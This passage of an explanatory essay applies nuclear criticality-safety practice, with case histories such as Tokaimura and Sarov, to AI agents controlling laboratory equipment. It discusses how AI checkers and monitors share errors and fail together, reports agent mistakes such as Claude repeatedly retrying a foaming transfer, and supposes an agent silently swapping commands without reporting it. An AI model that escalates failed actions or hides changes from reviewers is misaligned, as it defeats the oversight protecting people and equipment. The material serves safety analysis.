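That judgement can be wrong. The NRC's *NMSS-0021* reports that inspectors found the American gaseous diffusion plants, which enriched uranium, counting some events as one of the two contingencies because the plants considered them unlikely, although no specific control made them so. The Portsmouth plant, for example, treated the failure of a bank of evaporators as unlikely even though the bank had a history of failing.

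The NRC objected that few events, apart from natural ones such as earthquakes and floods, are unlikely in themselves. Usually some feature of the equipment, or of the way people run it, makes an event unlikely. If the plant does not identify that feature, nobody knows to maintain it or to be careful about changing it. The plants' operator consulted the American standards body, which agreed with the NRC. The NRC considered the problem isolated and of low safety significance, and dropped it as a general issue in January 2001. Its 2005 guidance still warns against similar errors, such as relying on a pump to break down before too much uranium collects inside it, when nobody has observed such a breakdown.

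An analyst can also count two contingencies where one is enough to cause an accident. This happened before the 1978 accident at the Idaho Chemical Processing Plant. McLaughlin and colleagues report that safety analysts had recognised four years earlier that a certain chemical solution would be dangerous if it became too dilute, but had wrongly assumed that its flow would also have to stop for an accident to happen.

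A leaking water valve then diluted the solution over about a month. Four safeguards could have revealed the dilution, but all were missing or out of use before the accident. One alarm was out of order, and the plant had never installed another that appeared on its drawings. A chart recorder had run out of paper, and the operators were using an old version of the procedure that lacked a sampling check. Shielding protected the staff, and nobody received a significant dose.

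The principle also covers only changes that somebody has thought of. At Windscale in England in 1970, a trap in the pipework, meant to stop contamination from flowing backwards, also kept some solvent from draining away. The solvent stayed in a vessel for months, perhaps as long as two years, and picked up plutonium from passing batches until a brief chain reaction occurred. Neither of the two people in the plant received more than about 2 rad. McLaughlin and colleagues say the case illustrates how impractical it is to calculate the probability of a criticality accident in a specific process.

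ONR nevertheless wants plants to supplement double contingency with other methods, such as design-basis analysis, which matches the protection to how often an initiating event is likely to occur and how much harm it could do. Where appropriate, ONR also wants a probabilistic analysis of the whole plant. It adds that some processes will need more protection than either double contingency or design-basis analysis would suggest. These additions are sensible where a process has many known routes to an accident, since the small risks add up. They would probably not have helped at Windscale, because an analyst cannot assign a probability to a route nobody has noticed.

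### Tokaimura, 1999

The accident at Tokaimura, Japan, is a hard test of the principle because the approved process had two protections. The company JCO was preparing a uranium solution for an experimental reactor. The approved procedure sent the solution to storage tanks whose design prevented a chain reaction even if they held the whole order, and a separate limit restricted how much uranium workers could handle in a batch. The plant also had a precipitation tank, which lacked the storage tanks' protective design but was safe with one batch at a time.

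JCO had been departing from the approved process for years. Richardson (2000), in *U.S. DOE Trip Report of Visit to Tokyo and Toki-mura, Japan*, relayed the findings of three American specialists who visited the plant shortly after the accident. They learned that in 1986 the plant had begun, without any review, to dissolve uranium in a steel bucket instead of the approved vessel, which saved about an hour. The company later wrote the bucket into its procedure. According to the NRC's study of the accident (2000), the manufacturing and quality-assurance divisions approved that revision, but the safety division did not review it.

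The last change came just before the 1999 job. The storage tanks were awkward to empty because their tap was close to the floor. The precipitation tank was easier to empty and had a stirrer that could blend the batches. Somebody decided, apparently to save time, that the workers should pour the solution straight into the precipitation tank and let several batches accumulate. That one decision bypassed the safe storage tanks and broke the batch limit.

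On 30 September 1999, as two workers were pouring in the final batch, a chain reaction began that lasted about 20 hours. The two workers received estimated doses of 16–20 and 6–10 gray equivalent (one gray equivalent is very roughly 100 rem) and died 82 and 210 days later. A third worker, a few metres away, received 1–4.5 gray equivalent and survived. The authorities told about 310,000 people to stay indoors.

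No equipment had failed. The accident required both using the wrong tank and adding too much uranium, and either alone would have been harmless. The same decision led to both, since part of the tank's appeal was that it could blend several batches. A reviewer who only counted changes would have counted two, but under the NRC's later reading, related actions by the same people would not have qualified as two contingencies.

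The principle therefore identifies the weakness correctly. It is much less certain that the principle would have prevented the accident, because JCO kept its changes from the people who might have applied it. According to the NRC, company spokesmen told the press that they had not submitted the revised procedure because they knew the regulator would refuse it.

When it licensed the plant, the regulator also made a mistake by accepting JCO's conclusion that a criticality accident was not credible. The American visitors believed this conclusion must have relied heavily on workers following the procedures. Because it had accepted the conclusion, the regulator required neither a criticality alarm nor an emergency plan. The accident began at about 10:35 a.m., but nobody told the workers at a neighbouring lumber yard to leave until about 3 p.m.

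The Nuclear Safety Commission's *A Summary of the Report of the Criticality Accident Investigation Committee* (1999), from the official Japanese inquiry, recommended that such equipment have limits on both its volume and the mass of uranium. A vessel too small to hold a dangerous volume would still be an effective safeguard if a company made another decision like JCO's, but a mass limit would not be if the same workers were responsible for observing it.

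Officials at a Japanese research institute asked the American visitors, "To what extent must one be prepared for workers not following any rules?" The visitors answered that workers must understand why the limits matter to their own safety. JCO had taught its workers the limits but not the consequences of criticality. The visitors also recommended that analysts not call an accident incredible if that conclusion relies significantly on what workers do. This second recommendation is the stronger safeguard because it still works when training has failed.

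### Whether a wrong command is unlikely

Nobody wrote these rules for AI agents, but their definitions imply that a laboratory must expect its agent to issue wrong commands. An agent that issued 1,000 commands a day would issue about 18 million in the 50 years that ONR takes as a plant's lifetime. A wrong command would count as unlikely only if the agent issued no more than about one in that time.

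Published experience gives no reason to expect such accuracy. The agent at the Advanced Light Source assigned an axis name to the wrong device while building a single control panel, and Claude's second attempt at Genentech made the bubbles worse. Most wrong commands are harmless, so the rate of dangerous ones must be lower, but we can't estimate it from these cases.

In ONR's terms, a wrong command is an initiating event, and the contingency is the physical change that follows if the command takes effect. The NRC does not let a plant count a regular event as a contingency by itself, but such an event may be part of one if the whole combination of events is unlikely. A wrong command together with the failure of a well-maintained hardware limit could therefore count as one contingency, because the limit makes the combination unlikely.

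For example, a chemical vessel might explode only if it overheats while its cooling is off. If an agent controls both the heater and the cooling valve, it could cause both conditions by misreading its instructions once, so the design has no double contingency however carefully the agent works. The laboratory could add a cut-out that disconnects the heater at a fixed temperature, and move the cooling to a circuit that no software can switch off. An explosion would then require both the cut-out and the cooling to fail, and a bad command could not cause either one to fail. The laboratory would still have to look for shared causes of failure, such as one technician who services both devices incorrectly.

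The NRC's guidance lets an analyst dismiss, as too improbable to consider, a sequence of many unlikely human actions "for which there is no reason or motive". But the departures at Tokaimura did have a reason, which was to make the work quicker or easier. An agent instructed to finish a job efficiently could have the same reason at every step, so the length of a chain of errors is poor evidence that it will not happen.

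### Good behaviour as a contingency

The NRC's finding about "unlikely events" suggests that a laboratory should not count an agent's trained refusal of dangerous commands as one of the two protections. Under that finding, a change counts as unlikely only if the plant can identify what makes it so, maintain that feature and control any alterations to it. An agent's good behaviour so far doesn't meet this standard, because nothing physical keeps the agent behaving that way. A new version of the model, a reworded instruction or a false database entry could change the behaviour without anyone touching the apparatus. If a separate device blocks the dangerous command, the protection comes from the device rather than the agent. Counting on the agent's refusal would repeat the mistake made with the Portsmouth evaporators.

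The best objection to this argument is that regulators sometimes rely on skilled people who follow procedures. The NRC accepts some purely procedural arrangements. In one of its examples, two operators, or an operator and a supervisor, must both confirm that a container will stay within its limit before anyone adds material. The margin is so wide that they would have to break the limit several times to cause an accident. ONR does not forbid relying on procedures alone, but it expects a robust justification. If a tired person with a checklist can contribute to a contingency, it seems arbitrary to exclude an agent that reads the whole checklist every time. Excluding it could even do harm if that led a laboratory to keep a less reliable person in the job.

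Regulators give little weight to an operator's skill as such. The NRC does not accept two actions by a single operator if nobody verifies them. It also rejects checks that depend on subjective judgement, such as whether a tank is "essentially empty", and tasks with many steps where an error could occur, such as drawing, labelling, analysing, recording and reading a single sample.

Much of an agent's work is of this last kind, because it has to interpret a request, find the right channel and write a script. The procedures that the NRC does accept tend to be simple, with a second person confirming each action and enough margin to tolerate several mistakes.

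An agent's check could reasonably form part of a procedural control on the same terms, for example if the agent's only task were to confirm the code on a bottle and a supervisor confirmed the code separately before a pump could start. The reply therefore depends on the arrangement around agents, not on their being less reliable than people. At some tasks they are probably more reliable. But people who work beside dangerous material have their own lives to protect, which gives them a reason for caution that an agent lacks. The American visitors to Tokaimura relied on this when they recommended better training, although the JCO workers hardly had that reason either, because they did not know the danger.

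The American Nuclear Society's exception for shielded operations depends on protecting everyone beyond the shielded area. Agents often work in rooms with nobody inside, so a similar exception might apply to them. A laboratory could then accept a single contingency if the worst outcome were the loss of equipment it could afford to replace, but not if an accident might destroy the building or release something toxic outside.

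Even behind shielding, where prevention relies mainly on procedures, a single inadvertent departure from those procedures must not be able to cause an accident. An agent's script can send dozens of commands that all rest on one misunderstanding. A laboratory should therefore treat the whole script as a single departure and work out what the apparatus would do if every command in it were wrong in the same way.

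## Independence and common-cause failure

Two safety controls protect people much better than one only if they seldom fail together. The double-contingency principle therefore calls for independent changes, and the NRC looks for separate causes behind them. Statisticians instead call two failures, A and B, *statistically independent* if knowing that B has happened does not change the probability of A. The probability that both happen is then the probability of A times the probability of B.

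A *common-cause failure* is one event or error that makes two or more safety controls fail together. For example, a power cut might stop a cooling pump and also silence the alarm that should report the stopped pump. When controls share a cause of failure, multiplying their separate failure probabilities makes them look safer than they are.

### The beta-factor model

Analysts usually allow for common causes with the *beta factor*, the share of a control's failures whose cause disables the whole group of controls. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026), a paper on reliability mathematics, notes that the beta-factor model is still the default in standards such as IEC 61508, which covers electronic safety systems.

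Suppose each of two controls fails once in 100 demands, where a demand is an occasion when the control has to act. If the failures are independent, both controls fail in 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 of demands, or once in 10,000.

Now suppose that a tenth of each control's failures have a shared cause, so that beta is 0.1. The shared cause defeats both controls in 0.001 of demands. Each control also fails independently in 0.009 of demands, and these failures coincide in 0.009 × 0.009 = 0.000081 of demands. The total is 0.001081, or about 1.1 in 1,000. Both controls fail together about eleven times as often as they would if all their failures were independent. Each control is still as reliable as before, so a laboratory that tested them one at a time would not notice the difference.

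Adding a third control of the same kind only lowers the rate at which all the controls fail together from 1.08 to 1.00 in 1,000 demands, whereas three independent controls would all fail together once in a million. Reducing the shared portion of failures helps much more. With two controls and a beta of 0.01, the rate is about 0.2 in 1,000.

The model is crude because it assumes that a shared cause always disables every control in the group. The value of beta also has to come from experience with similar equipment, so it is partly a guess for a new kind of control.

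### Three accidents that got past a second check

In the Los Alamos accident of April 1952, two people working separately made the same arithmetic error, but they presumably had the same numbers and used much the same method. The graph that the team failed to plot would have been a better check than another calculation, because reading a curve does not repeat the arithmetic. It would still have used the same measurements, so a faulty instrument could have made both the calculation and the graph wrong. The automatic shutdown relied on neither the arithmetic nor the graph, and McLaughlin and colleagues report that it ended the excursion without damage.

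On 30 January 1963, the Siberian Chemical Combine had an accident on a line that recovered uranium from waste. The line's only protection was a limit on how much uranium a vessel could hold, and staff could keep to it only if they had the right laboratory results. The laboratory could report those results in either of two formats. A shift supervisor miscopied a result into the work orders, recording a tenth of the true uranium content.

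A fresh sample of the dissolved material should have exposed the error. But when an operator telephoned for the result, the laboratory gave the figure for a different vessel. By coincidence, that vessel held a solution a tenth as concentrated, so the figure agreed with the work order. The next supervisor then reused the solution to dissolve another batch, whose paperwork contained the same tenfold error. Nine excursions followed over about ten hours, and four people standing 10 metres away received between 6 and 17 rad.

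Bad luck explains more of this accident than of the other two. The copying error did not cause the telephone error, so the sample was a reasonably independent check that happened to fail. But staff accepted an answer they expected, and would probably have queried a surprising one. When people question a check only if its result surprises them, they miss errors that match their expectations. The copying error also corrupted the figures for two batches, so it would have been wrong to treat the batches as separate risks.

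The accident on 2 December, in which liquid built up undetected, was a common-cause failure. The vessel that filled was the backup for two traps on the plant's vacuum system, and all three had the same kind of level indicator. The indicators responded only to liquids that conduct electricity, such as the water-based solutions the designers had expected. Organic solvents hardly conduct, so they could collect undetected in the backup as well as in the traps. The same indicators on additional backup vessels would not have detected the solvents either.

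The designers' mistake also spoiled the emergency response. Staff added a neutron-absorbing solution, expecting it to mix with water-based contents, but it did not mix with the solvent. The alarm worked because it detected gamma rays and did not depend on what the liquid was. Nobody was near the vessel or received a significant dose.

### Programs written separately

Accident reports cannot show how often separate checks fail together, because nobody records every occasion when one of them worked. In an experiment, researchers can count both the joint failures and the occasions when a check worked. The best-known such experiment tested N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs to the same specification, and a computer runs them all and takes the majority answer.

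For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986), students at two American universities wrote 27 programs for a simplified anti-missile system. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another. Each program first had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the screening would not remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same million random cases and compared the results with those of a trusted reference program.

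Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more failed together on 1,255 cases, whereas independent failures would have produced about 126 such cases.

About half of the faults involved two or more programs, and every common fault the researchers had analysed appeared at both universities. The programs had to tell whether three points lie on a straight line, which happens at two angles, and more than one student forgot one of them. This mistake made one program fail on 231 cases and another on 37. The first program failed this way on only about 1 in 4,300 cases overall, but it failed on all 37 of the cases where the second program did.

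Some supporters of N-version programming criticised the study. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* responds that the critics had described it inaccurately. Knight and Leveson had tested one problem, with programs of about 1,000 lines at most, and they inferred only that N-version systems may be less reliable than the theory predicts.

Forty years later, the result held when AI agents wrote the programs. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original specification to five agent systems running 23 models and asked for programs in three languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the screening. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million cases, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. More than half of the comparable pairs from different agent systems failed on exactly the same cases.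 Many programs calculated the circle that passes through three points, but the specification required the smallest circle that contains them.

Voting still reduced the average number of failed cases from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, and the highest number from 10,469 to 419. In each of the three languages, two or more programs also failed together on exactly 419 cases. Voting thus seems to have removed most of the errors unique to one program and left a set of shared ones, much as the beta-factor model would predict.

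### Language models that make the same mistakes

A laboratory agent also has to judge what a request means and whether a plan is safe. Several groups have measured how often different models make the same errors of judgement, though mostly on examination questions and similar tasks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. More accurate models agreed on more of their errors, even when they came from different developers.

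*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) later found strong dependence among more recent models. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judged which of two answers was better. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but they made errors together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. The paper estimates the equivalent number of independent judges as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. With a correlation of 0.56, the three models were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges.

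The correlation between good models' errors barely changed when Hossain and colleagues adjusted for question difficulty, measured by how weaker models had done. This suggests that good models do not share errors merely because they all fail the hardest questions. The researchers did not identify the cause.

The evidence on stronger models is mixed. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write programs for 224 problems. The stronger models had more distinctive failures, though the models tested were mostly smaller or older than those in the judging study. Programs from different models still failed on the same tests far more often than chance would explain, especially on edge cases such as the largest permitted input. This is a concern for laboratory work, where the dangerous commands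 are often those near a limit.

Averages for pairs of models can also understate the chance that every check fails at once. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that all 67 models in one comparison failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems (about 5%), roughly twice the share predicted from the correlations between pairs. The count is small, and wrong answer keys could account for some of these failures.

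*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) calculates a beta factor of about 0.46 for AI reviewers built on models from seven vendors, when each reviewer misses one fault in ten. It says the range expected under IEC 61508 for diverse programmable electronics is only 0.005 to 0.05. At a beta of 0.46, two reviewers would both miss nearly 5% of faults, compared with 1% if they were independent, and all seven would still miss more than 4.5%. The calculation assumes there are some faults that every reviewer is certain to miss, and beta could be lower if their errors overlap less completely. Nobody appears to have published a beta factor for models that check commands to laboratory equipment.

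### Checking an agent with a model

The weakest arrangement is for one model to plan, check and approve a command, because a model that has misread a request once is likely to misread it again. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found that when small models estimated quantities, the errors in repeated answers from one model had a correlation of about 0.91, compared with 0.59 between different models.

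*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 models that both solved problems and judged solutions. It measured how much more often a solution was right if the checker had accepted it. This gain was smallest when a model checked its own work, larger when it checked another model from the same family, and largest when it checked a model from a different family. More accurate models were also more likely to accept wrong solutions from themselves or their own family. Part of the reason may be that recent models already check their work while solving a problem, so another check adds little.

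*Verification Mirage* (2026) had six models judge the same wrong answers to questions about medical images. Each model was more likely to accept its own wrong answers than another model's, even after the researchers adjusted for how lenient it was in general.

A second model from the same developer is better than a second run of the same model. It is less clear how much more a laboratory gains by choosing a model from a different developer. In Kim and colleagues' data, sharing a developer raised the agreement between two models' errors by only about two to seven percentage points. Hossain and colleagues found almost no difference, with an average correlation of 0.40 among Google's Gemini models and 0.42 between leading models from different developers. Lu and colleagues found a clear advantage across families, but mostly with older open models. Changing developer costs little and also guards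 against an outage or a faulty update at one company, but it doesn't justify multiplying the two models' failure rates as if they were independent.

None of this helps if the planner and the checker read the same faulty sensor or record. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) proposes counting the smallest number of faults that could mislead enough reviewers to approve an action. If three of five reviewers must agree, and three of them read the same out-of-date measurement, the count is one, whichever models the reviewers use. Adding reviewers cannot raise the count while three approvals remain enough. Two seemingly separate data services that draw on one database also count as one. The argument rests on logic and simulation instead of field data, but the December 1963 accident fits it.

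If the mislabelled axis at the Advanced Light Source had come from a wrong device entry in a shared file, a checker that read the same file would have confirmed the mistake, even if a different developer had built the checker. The scientist who caught the error could compare the panel with the machine itself.

The software that combines the reviewers' votes can also fail. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) points out that adding agents cannot reduce the system's failure rate below that of this software.

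### Kinds of diversity that help

Nogueira and colleagues compared several ways of making programs differ. They grouped the programs in threes, took each group's majority vote, and measured the improvement as a fraction of what would be expected if the programs failed independently.

| What varied within the group | Share of the expected gain when it was the same | Share when it differed |
|---|---|---|
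| Model | 27% | 44% |
| Programming language | 37% | 44% |
| Style of instructions | 41% | 44% |

Changing the model helped most, while rewording the instructions hardly helped, so a laboratory that tells one copy of a model to act as "planner" and another as "safety officer" has probably gained little independence. Even groups of different models achieved less than half of the expected gain. The most reliable pairing was right 97% of the time, slightly less often than its better member alone.

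Mixing strong and weak models makes their errors more independent but can make the group less accurate. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, the errors of leading models and small open models had a correlation of only 0.07. Adding five small models to six leading ones doubled the equivalent number of independent judges, from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed group's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for a group of three leading models from different developers. A weak checker makes different mistakes partly because it makes more of them. The extra mistakes matter less if the checker can only block commands, because they would then mostly cause delays, although the checker could still miss a dangerous command.

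Using separate evidence probably helps more than using a separate model. He and Yu show that one model reading independent sources can withstand a fault that defeats three different models reading one source. The single model would still be vulnerable to its own flaws, so it is best to vary both the sources and the models. Sensors that use different physical principles are better still. At the Siberian plant, a radiation detector picked up what the level indicators could not, but only after the chain reaction had started. A level sensor that did not depend on conductivity could have given an earlier warning.

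Knight and Leveson drew a practical lesson from hardware engineers, who look for ways that parts could fail together and change the design to remove them, rather than expecting separate design teams to produce different faults by chance. In the earlier example of a chemical vessel, the heater's cut-out cannot share the agent's misreading of its instructions. But if both rely on the same thermometer and it reads low, the agent will keep heating and the cut-out will not act. The cut-out needs its own thermometer, preferably of a different type and calibrated by a different person.

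## Hazard review before an experiment

A *hazard review* is a documented examination of what could go wrong in an experiment, which an organisation completes before it authorises the work. For example, before anyone switches on a heater, somebody has to check whether the agent and the heater's cut-out rely on the same thermometer.

### What a review produces

Reviewers first list the *credible abnormal conditions*, the departures from the plan that could realistically happen. For the chemical vessel that could explode if it overheated without cooling, these would include a heater that sticks on, a blocked cooling pipe, a thermometer that reads low and a delivery of the wrong chemical. The reviewers then match each condition with the safety controls that would prevent it or limit the harm. The matched list makes gaps easy to see. It also shows whether the whole experiment depends on one control,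 since that control will appear beside every condition.

The review also sets the *operating envelope*, the range of conditions the reviewers have examined and approved for the experiment. For the vessel, this could be a maximum temperature, a maximum volume, a minimum flow of cooling water and a list of permitted chemicals. Conditions outside the envelope may also be safe, but the reviewers have not assessed them.

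Predictions become less reliable outside the measured range. In July 1954, experimenters in Idaho deliberately gave a small reactor, BORAX-I, a sharper burst of power than in earlier tests, intending to melt about 4% of its fuel plates. They had estimated from those tests that the burst would release 80 megajoules. McLaughlin and colleagues report that it released 135, and that a steam explosion destroyed the reactor and threw a mechanism weighing about a tonne some 30 feet into the air. Nobody received any radiation, because the team had chosen a remote site.

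Finally, the review specifies which changes require a new review. Fitting a different type of thermometer would clearly require one, as would giving the agent that runs the experiment a new model or access to another device.

### Reviews in practice

For fissionable material outside reactors, the usual document is a *criticality safety evaluation*. An analyst describes the operation, lists its normal and credible abnormal conditions, and calculates how close the material would come to a chain reaction in each. The analyst must also show that the calculation method correctly predicts known experimental results. The evaluation ends with the limits and equipment features that operators must maintain. American standards call for someone independent to confirm that the evaluation is adequate before work begins.

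The US Department of Energy has a formal procedure for changes at its more hazardous nuclear facilities, called the *unreviewed safety question* process (10 CFR 830.203). Each of these facilities has an approved safety analysis. The contractor that runs the facility must use the process before changing equipment or procedures that the analysis describes, before running any test or experiment that the analysis does not describe, and on discovering that the analysis itself may be inadequate.

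Staff then ask whether the change could make a known accident more likely or more severe, or create a kind of accident the analysis doesn't cover. If either is possible, the Department must approve the change first. Otherwise the contractor can record its reasoning and go ahead. A facility can therefore make hundreds of small changes without asking permission for each, but the contractor can't accept a new risk on the Department's behalf.

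The process works only if somebody recognises that a change is being made. The operators at Wood River Junction probably thought of the stirred tank as a quicker way to do the same washing. An agent could similarly replace one command with another that gets the same result, without reporting it.

Laboratories that host many small experiments use lighter reviews. At the Advanced Photon Source, an X-ray facility at Argonne National Laboratory, visiting scientists submit an Experiment Safety Assessment Form that lists the people, samples, equipment and hazards. Staff must approve it before the experiment starts. Such a form is practical for familiar work, but it relies on visitors to recognize and report the hazards of their own experiments.

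In 1963, the Russian weapons laboratory at Sarov had a stricter rule for one of its experimental machines. Staff could use it only for configurations they had already tested on another machine in the same building, so a prediction alone was not enough. On 9 March, the machine's chief and an operations engineer set up an experiment without doing those tests. Two days later, they were adjusting the machine with unauthorised attachments when a chain reaction began. The automatic shutdown did not act because its detectors were not operating. The two received about 370 and 550 rem and developed radiation sickness, but both survived. The rule was a good one, but nothing physically prevented the people in charge of the machine from ignoring it.

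### Three ways to look for hazards

Reviewers usually follow a systematic method to list abnormal conditions. Three methods are widely used, and each focuses on a different part of the problem.

In *failure modes and effects analysis* (FMEA), which the American military adopted in the late 1940s, analysts write down how each part of the equipment could fail, what would happen next and how anyone would notice. Many then rank the failures by severity and likelihood.

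The chemical company ICI developed the *hazard and operability study* (HAZOP) in Britain in the 1960s. A team divides a process into sections, states what should happen in each, and combines guide words such as "no", "more", "less", "reverse" and "as well as" with quantities such as flow and temperature. For "no flow" in a cooling pipe, for example, the team asks what could stop the water and what would happen in the vessel without it.

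*System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA) is the newest of the three. Nancy Leveson developed it at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Analysts first name the losses they want to avoid. They then draw a diagram of everyone and everything that gives commands or receives information, and work out when each command would be unsafe. Finally, they look for reasons why someone or something might give a command when it is unsafe.

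| | FMEA | HAZOP | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts from | Each part of the equipment | The intended behaviour of each section of a process | The losses to avoid and the structure of control |
| Typical question | How could this valve fail? | What if there is no flow here, or reverse flow? | When would it be unsafe to open this valve? |
| Readily finds | Broken parts with no backup | Unexpected physical conditions | Wrong commands and missing information |
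| Often misses | Accidents in which every part works, and combinations of failures | Conflicts between controllers, and dangers outside the team's experience | Which of the many dangers are likely |

Two past accidents show how FMEA and HAZOP differ. An FMEA would have suited the Idaho plant in 1978, where a water valve leaked and an alarm was out of order, although analysts often consider only one failure at a time and this accident involved two. It would have been less useful at the Siberian Chemical Combine in December 1963, because the level indicators that failed to detect the solvent were working as designed. A HAZOP team that asked "what if the liquid is something other than expected?" would have had a better chance of finding that hazard.

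The most important failures at Tokaimura were organizational. An STPA diagram can include managers and regulators, so with the company's permission, analysts could have examined what would happen if it changed a procedure without consulting its safety division.

STPA suits agents because it treats a wrong command as a problem even when no part is broken. Its main drawback is the number of entries it produces. At a facility as large as the Advanced Light Source, asking four questions about even a small fraction of the control channels would produce a list too long to use. STPA also gives no probabilities, so reviewers need another way to decide which entries matter. None of the three methods can reliably find a hazard like the trap in the pipework at Windscale, which depended on an effect that nobody had considered.

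### Claude and the foaming sample

Genentech's trial of the Model Hardware Standard is a useful case for STPA because no part appears to have broken. When bubbles in a protein sample caused errors, Claude retried with different settings and made more bubbles. Anthropic says researchers had to guide Claude to recognise the errors as physical failures that needed physical corrections, not software bugs.

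The losses to avoid are wasted protein and a false measurement. STPA has four types of unsafe control action, and each could occur here. Nobody has published the exact commands Claude sent, so some of the examples are hypothetical.

| Type of unsafe control action | Example in the protein test | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| A necessary action does not happen | Claude does not pause the run and have someone examine the well | Implied by the published accounts |
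| An action causes the harm | Claude repeats the transfer with new settings and makes more bubbles | Reported |
| An action comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | Claude draws the next sample before the bubbles have settled | Hypothetical |
| An action stops too soon or lasts too long | The liquid handler goes on mixing after bubbles begin to form | Hypothetical |

Next, an analyst would ask why Claude might do these things. In STPA, a controller acts on its *process model*, its picture of the state of the equipment. In Claude's process model, the software had a fault and the liquid was ordinary. If the liquid handler returned only an error message, that message could fit either a software fault or a well full of foam. Retrying with new settings is a reasonable response to many software faults, so the command made sense given Claude's incorrect process model.

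The analysis therefore suggests a rule that, after a failed transfer, the agent must get new evidence about the liquid from a camera or a person before it repeats the transfer. Reviewers could have written this rule without foreseeing bubbles, and unlike a rule that said only "watch for foam", it would also cover an empty well or a cracked plate.

The other methods would probably have found less of the problem. An FMEA might have listed a blocked pipette, but the pipette was not blocked. A HAZOP team could have identified the bubbles by asking about air "as well as" liquid. It would then have needed to ask how the agent would respond to them, which the standard guide words do not cover.

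The Genentech experiment put only some protein at risk. If the same agent had been adding a reactive chemical, a failed transfer might have left an unknown amount in the vessel, and a second attempt could have doubled the dose. The entries in the STPA table would hardly change, but the losses listed at the top of the analysis would include an explosion.

### Chelyabinsk-70, 1968

On Friday 5 April 1968, two specialists at Chelyabinsk-70, a Russian weapons laboratory in the Urals, finished an experiment and decided to stay and repeat it with one component added. The senior specialist wrote the procedure and expected the addition to make little difference.

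A chain reaction began during a step that the two specialists had to carry out beside the apparatus. The emergency system ended it, but too late to protect either of them. The junior specialist received 2,000 to 4,000 rem and died three days later. The senior specialist, who was standing further away, received 500 to 1,000 rem and died after 54 days. The senior specialist wrote in the experimental log that the component's contribution had "exceeded the expected magnitude".

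The laboratory already had a rule for this situation: "Every unmeasured system is assumed to be critical." Under this rule, experimenters must take precautions with a new arrangement until a measurement shows that it is safe, and an expert's estimate does not count as a measurement. The expert in this case was experienced and had run a nearly identical experiment a few hours earlier, but still made a badly wrong estimate.

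McLaughlin and colleagues report that investigators named as the primary cause the specialists' failure to return one part of the machine to its required position after the first experiment, rather than their misjudgment of the component. The required position gave a safety margin for the manual step, so the wrong estimate might have harmed nobody if the part had been in place. The specialists had also left a warning instrument switched off, and they worked without colleagues whom the rules required to attend.

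A reviewer who compared the two plans would have noticed the added component, but the more important difference was that the machine was no longer in the state the plan assumed. A review on paper should therefore be followed by a check of the actual equipment immediately before the start. This check is one of the easier parts of the review to automate, since a program can read positions and instrument settings and prevent the experiment from starting if any is wrong. The program would need sensors that measure the actual position of each part, not just a record of the last commanded position.

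The investigators blamed haste and overconfidence, along with weak control by managers and radiation-safety staff. Both specialists had theatre tickets for that evening, but this may not be a sufficient explanation, because people with evening plans usually work safely. The haste matters for double contingency because it may have caused both the wrong estimate and the wrong position. These look like two separate errors, but the same two people made both on the same evening.

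Even without a personal reason to hurry, an agent can reason as the senior specialist did, treating a new run as the previous one plus a small change. This is usually an efficient way to experiment, but it becomes dangerous when a small change in the settings has a large physical effect.

### Sarov, 1997

At Sarov on 17 June 1997, a 41-year-old physicist who had carried out several hundred criticality experiments set out to recreate one that had succeeded in 1972. The physicist copied the dimensions from the original logbook but got one digit wrong. The store had no part of the size in the physicist's notes, so the physicist used an available part that was closer to the wrong figure than to the right one. While the physicist was adding another part by hand, it slipped and fell into place, and a chain reaction began.

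A dosimeter on the physicist's chest recorded about 4,850 rad. The average dose over the body was lower but still far above fatal. The physicist died 66 hours later. The automatic shutdown operated but could not stop the reaction, which continued for about six and a half days.

The physicist had not completed the required paperwork and was breaking the rules by working alone. A review could have caught the mistake in at least three ways. Someone could have compared the new notes with the logbook. An analyst could have calculated what would happen with the dimensions as written, which would probably have shown the plan was unsafe. Or someone could have asked why the store had no part of the right size if the 1972 experiment had used one.

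But a reviewer might easily have approved the plan as a repeat of a successful experiment. The success in 1972 was good evidence only about the arrangement used then. A review of a repeat should therefore begin by checking that the plan matches the original. Comparing every figure is tedious for people but well suited to software. If the original records are in an old handwritten logbook, however, a program could misread a digit and repeat the physicist's error.

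*The Criticality Accident in Sarov* (2001), a report by the International Atomic Energy Agency, focuses on the accident's lessons rather than its direct causes. The laboratory's engineering controls and rules were reportedly considered adequate, yet they failed to prevent the accident. Since nobody can be certain that people will follow written procedures, the report recommends effective engineering controls wherever a serious accident could happen. It also recommends considering automation "wherever practicable".

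Automation would very likely have saved the physicist's life by keeping people out of the room, but it would not have corrected the wrong dimension in the notes. A robot using the same notes could have built the same arrangement, perhaps without dropping anything, and started the reaction with nobody in the room.

### Whether AI can do the review

Some researchers already use language models to help design experiments. *LabSafety Bench* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) surveyed graduate researchers at the University of Notre Dame and found that more than 10% did so regularly and more than 30% placed at least moderate trust in the models' suggestions.

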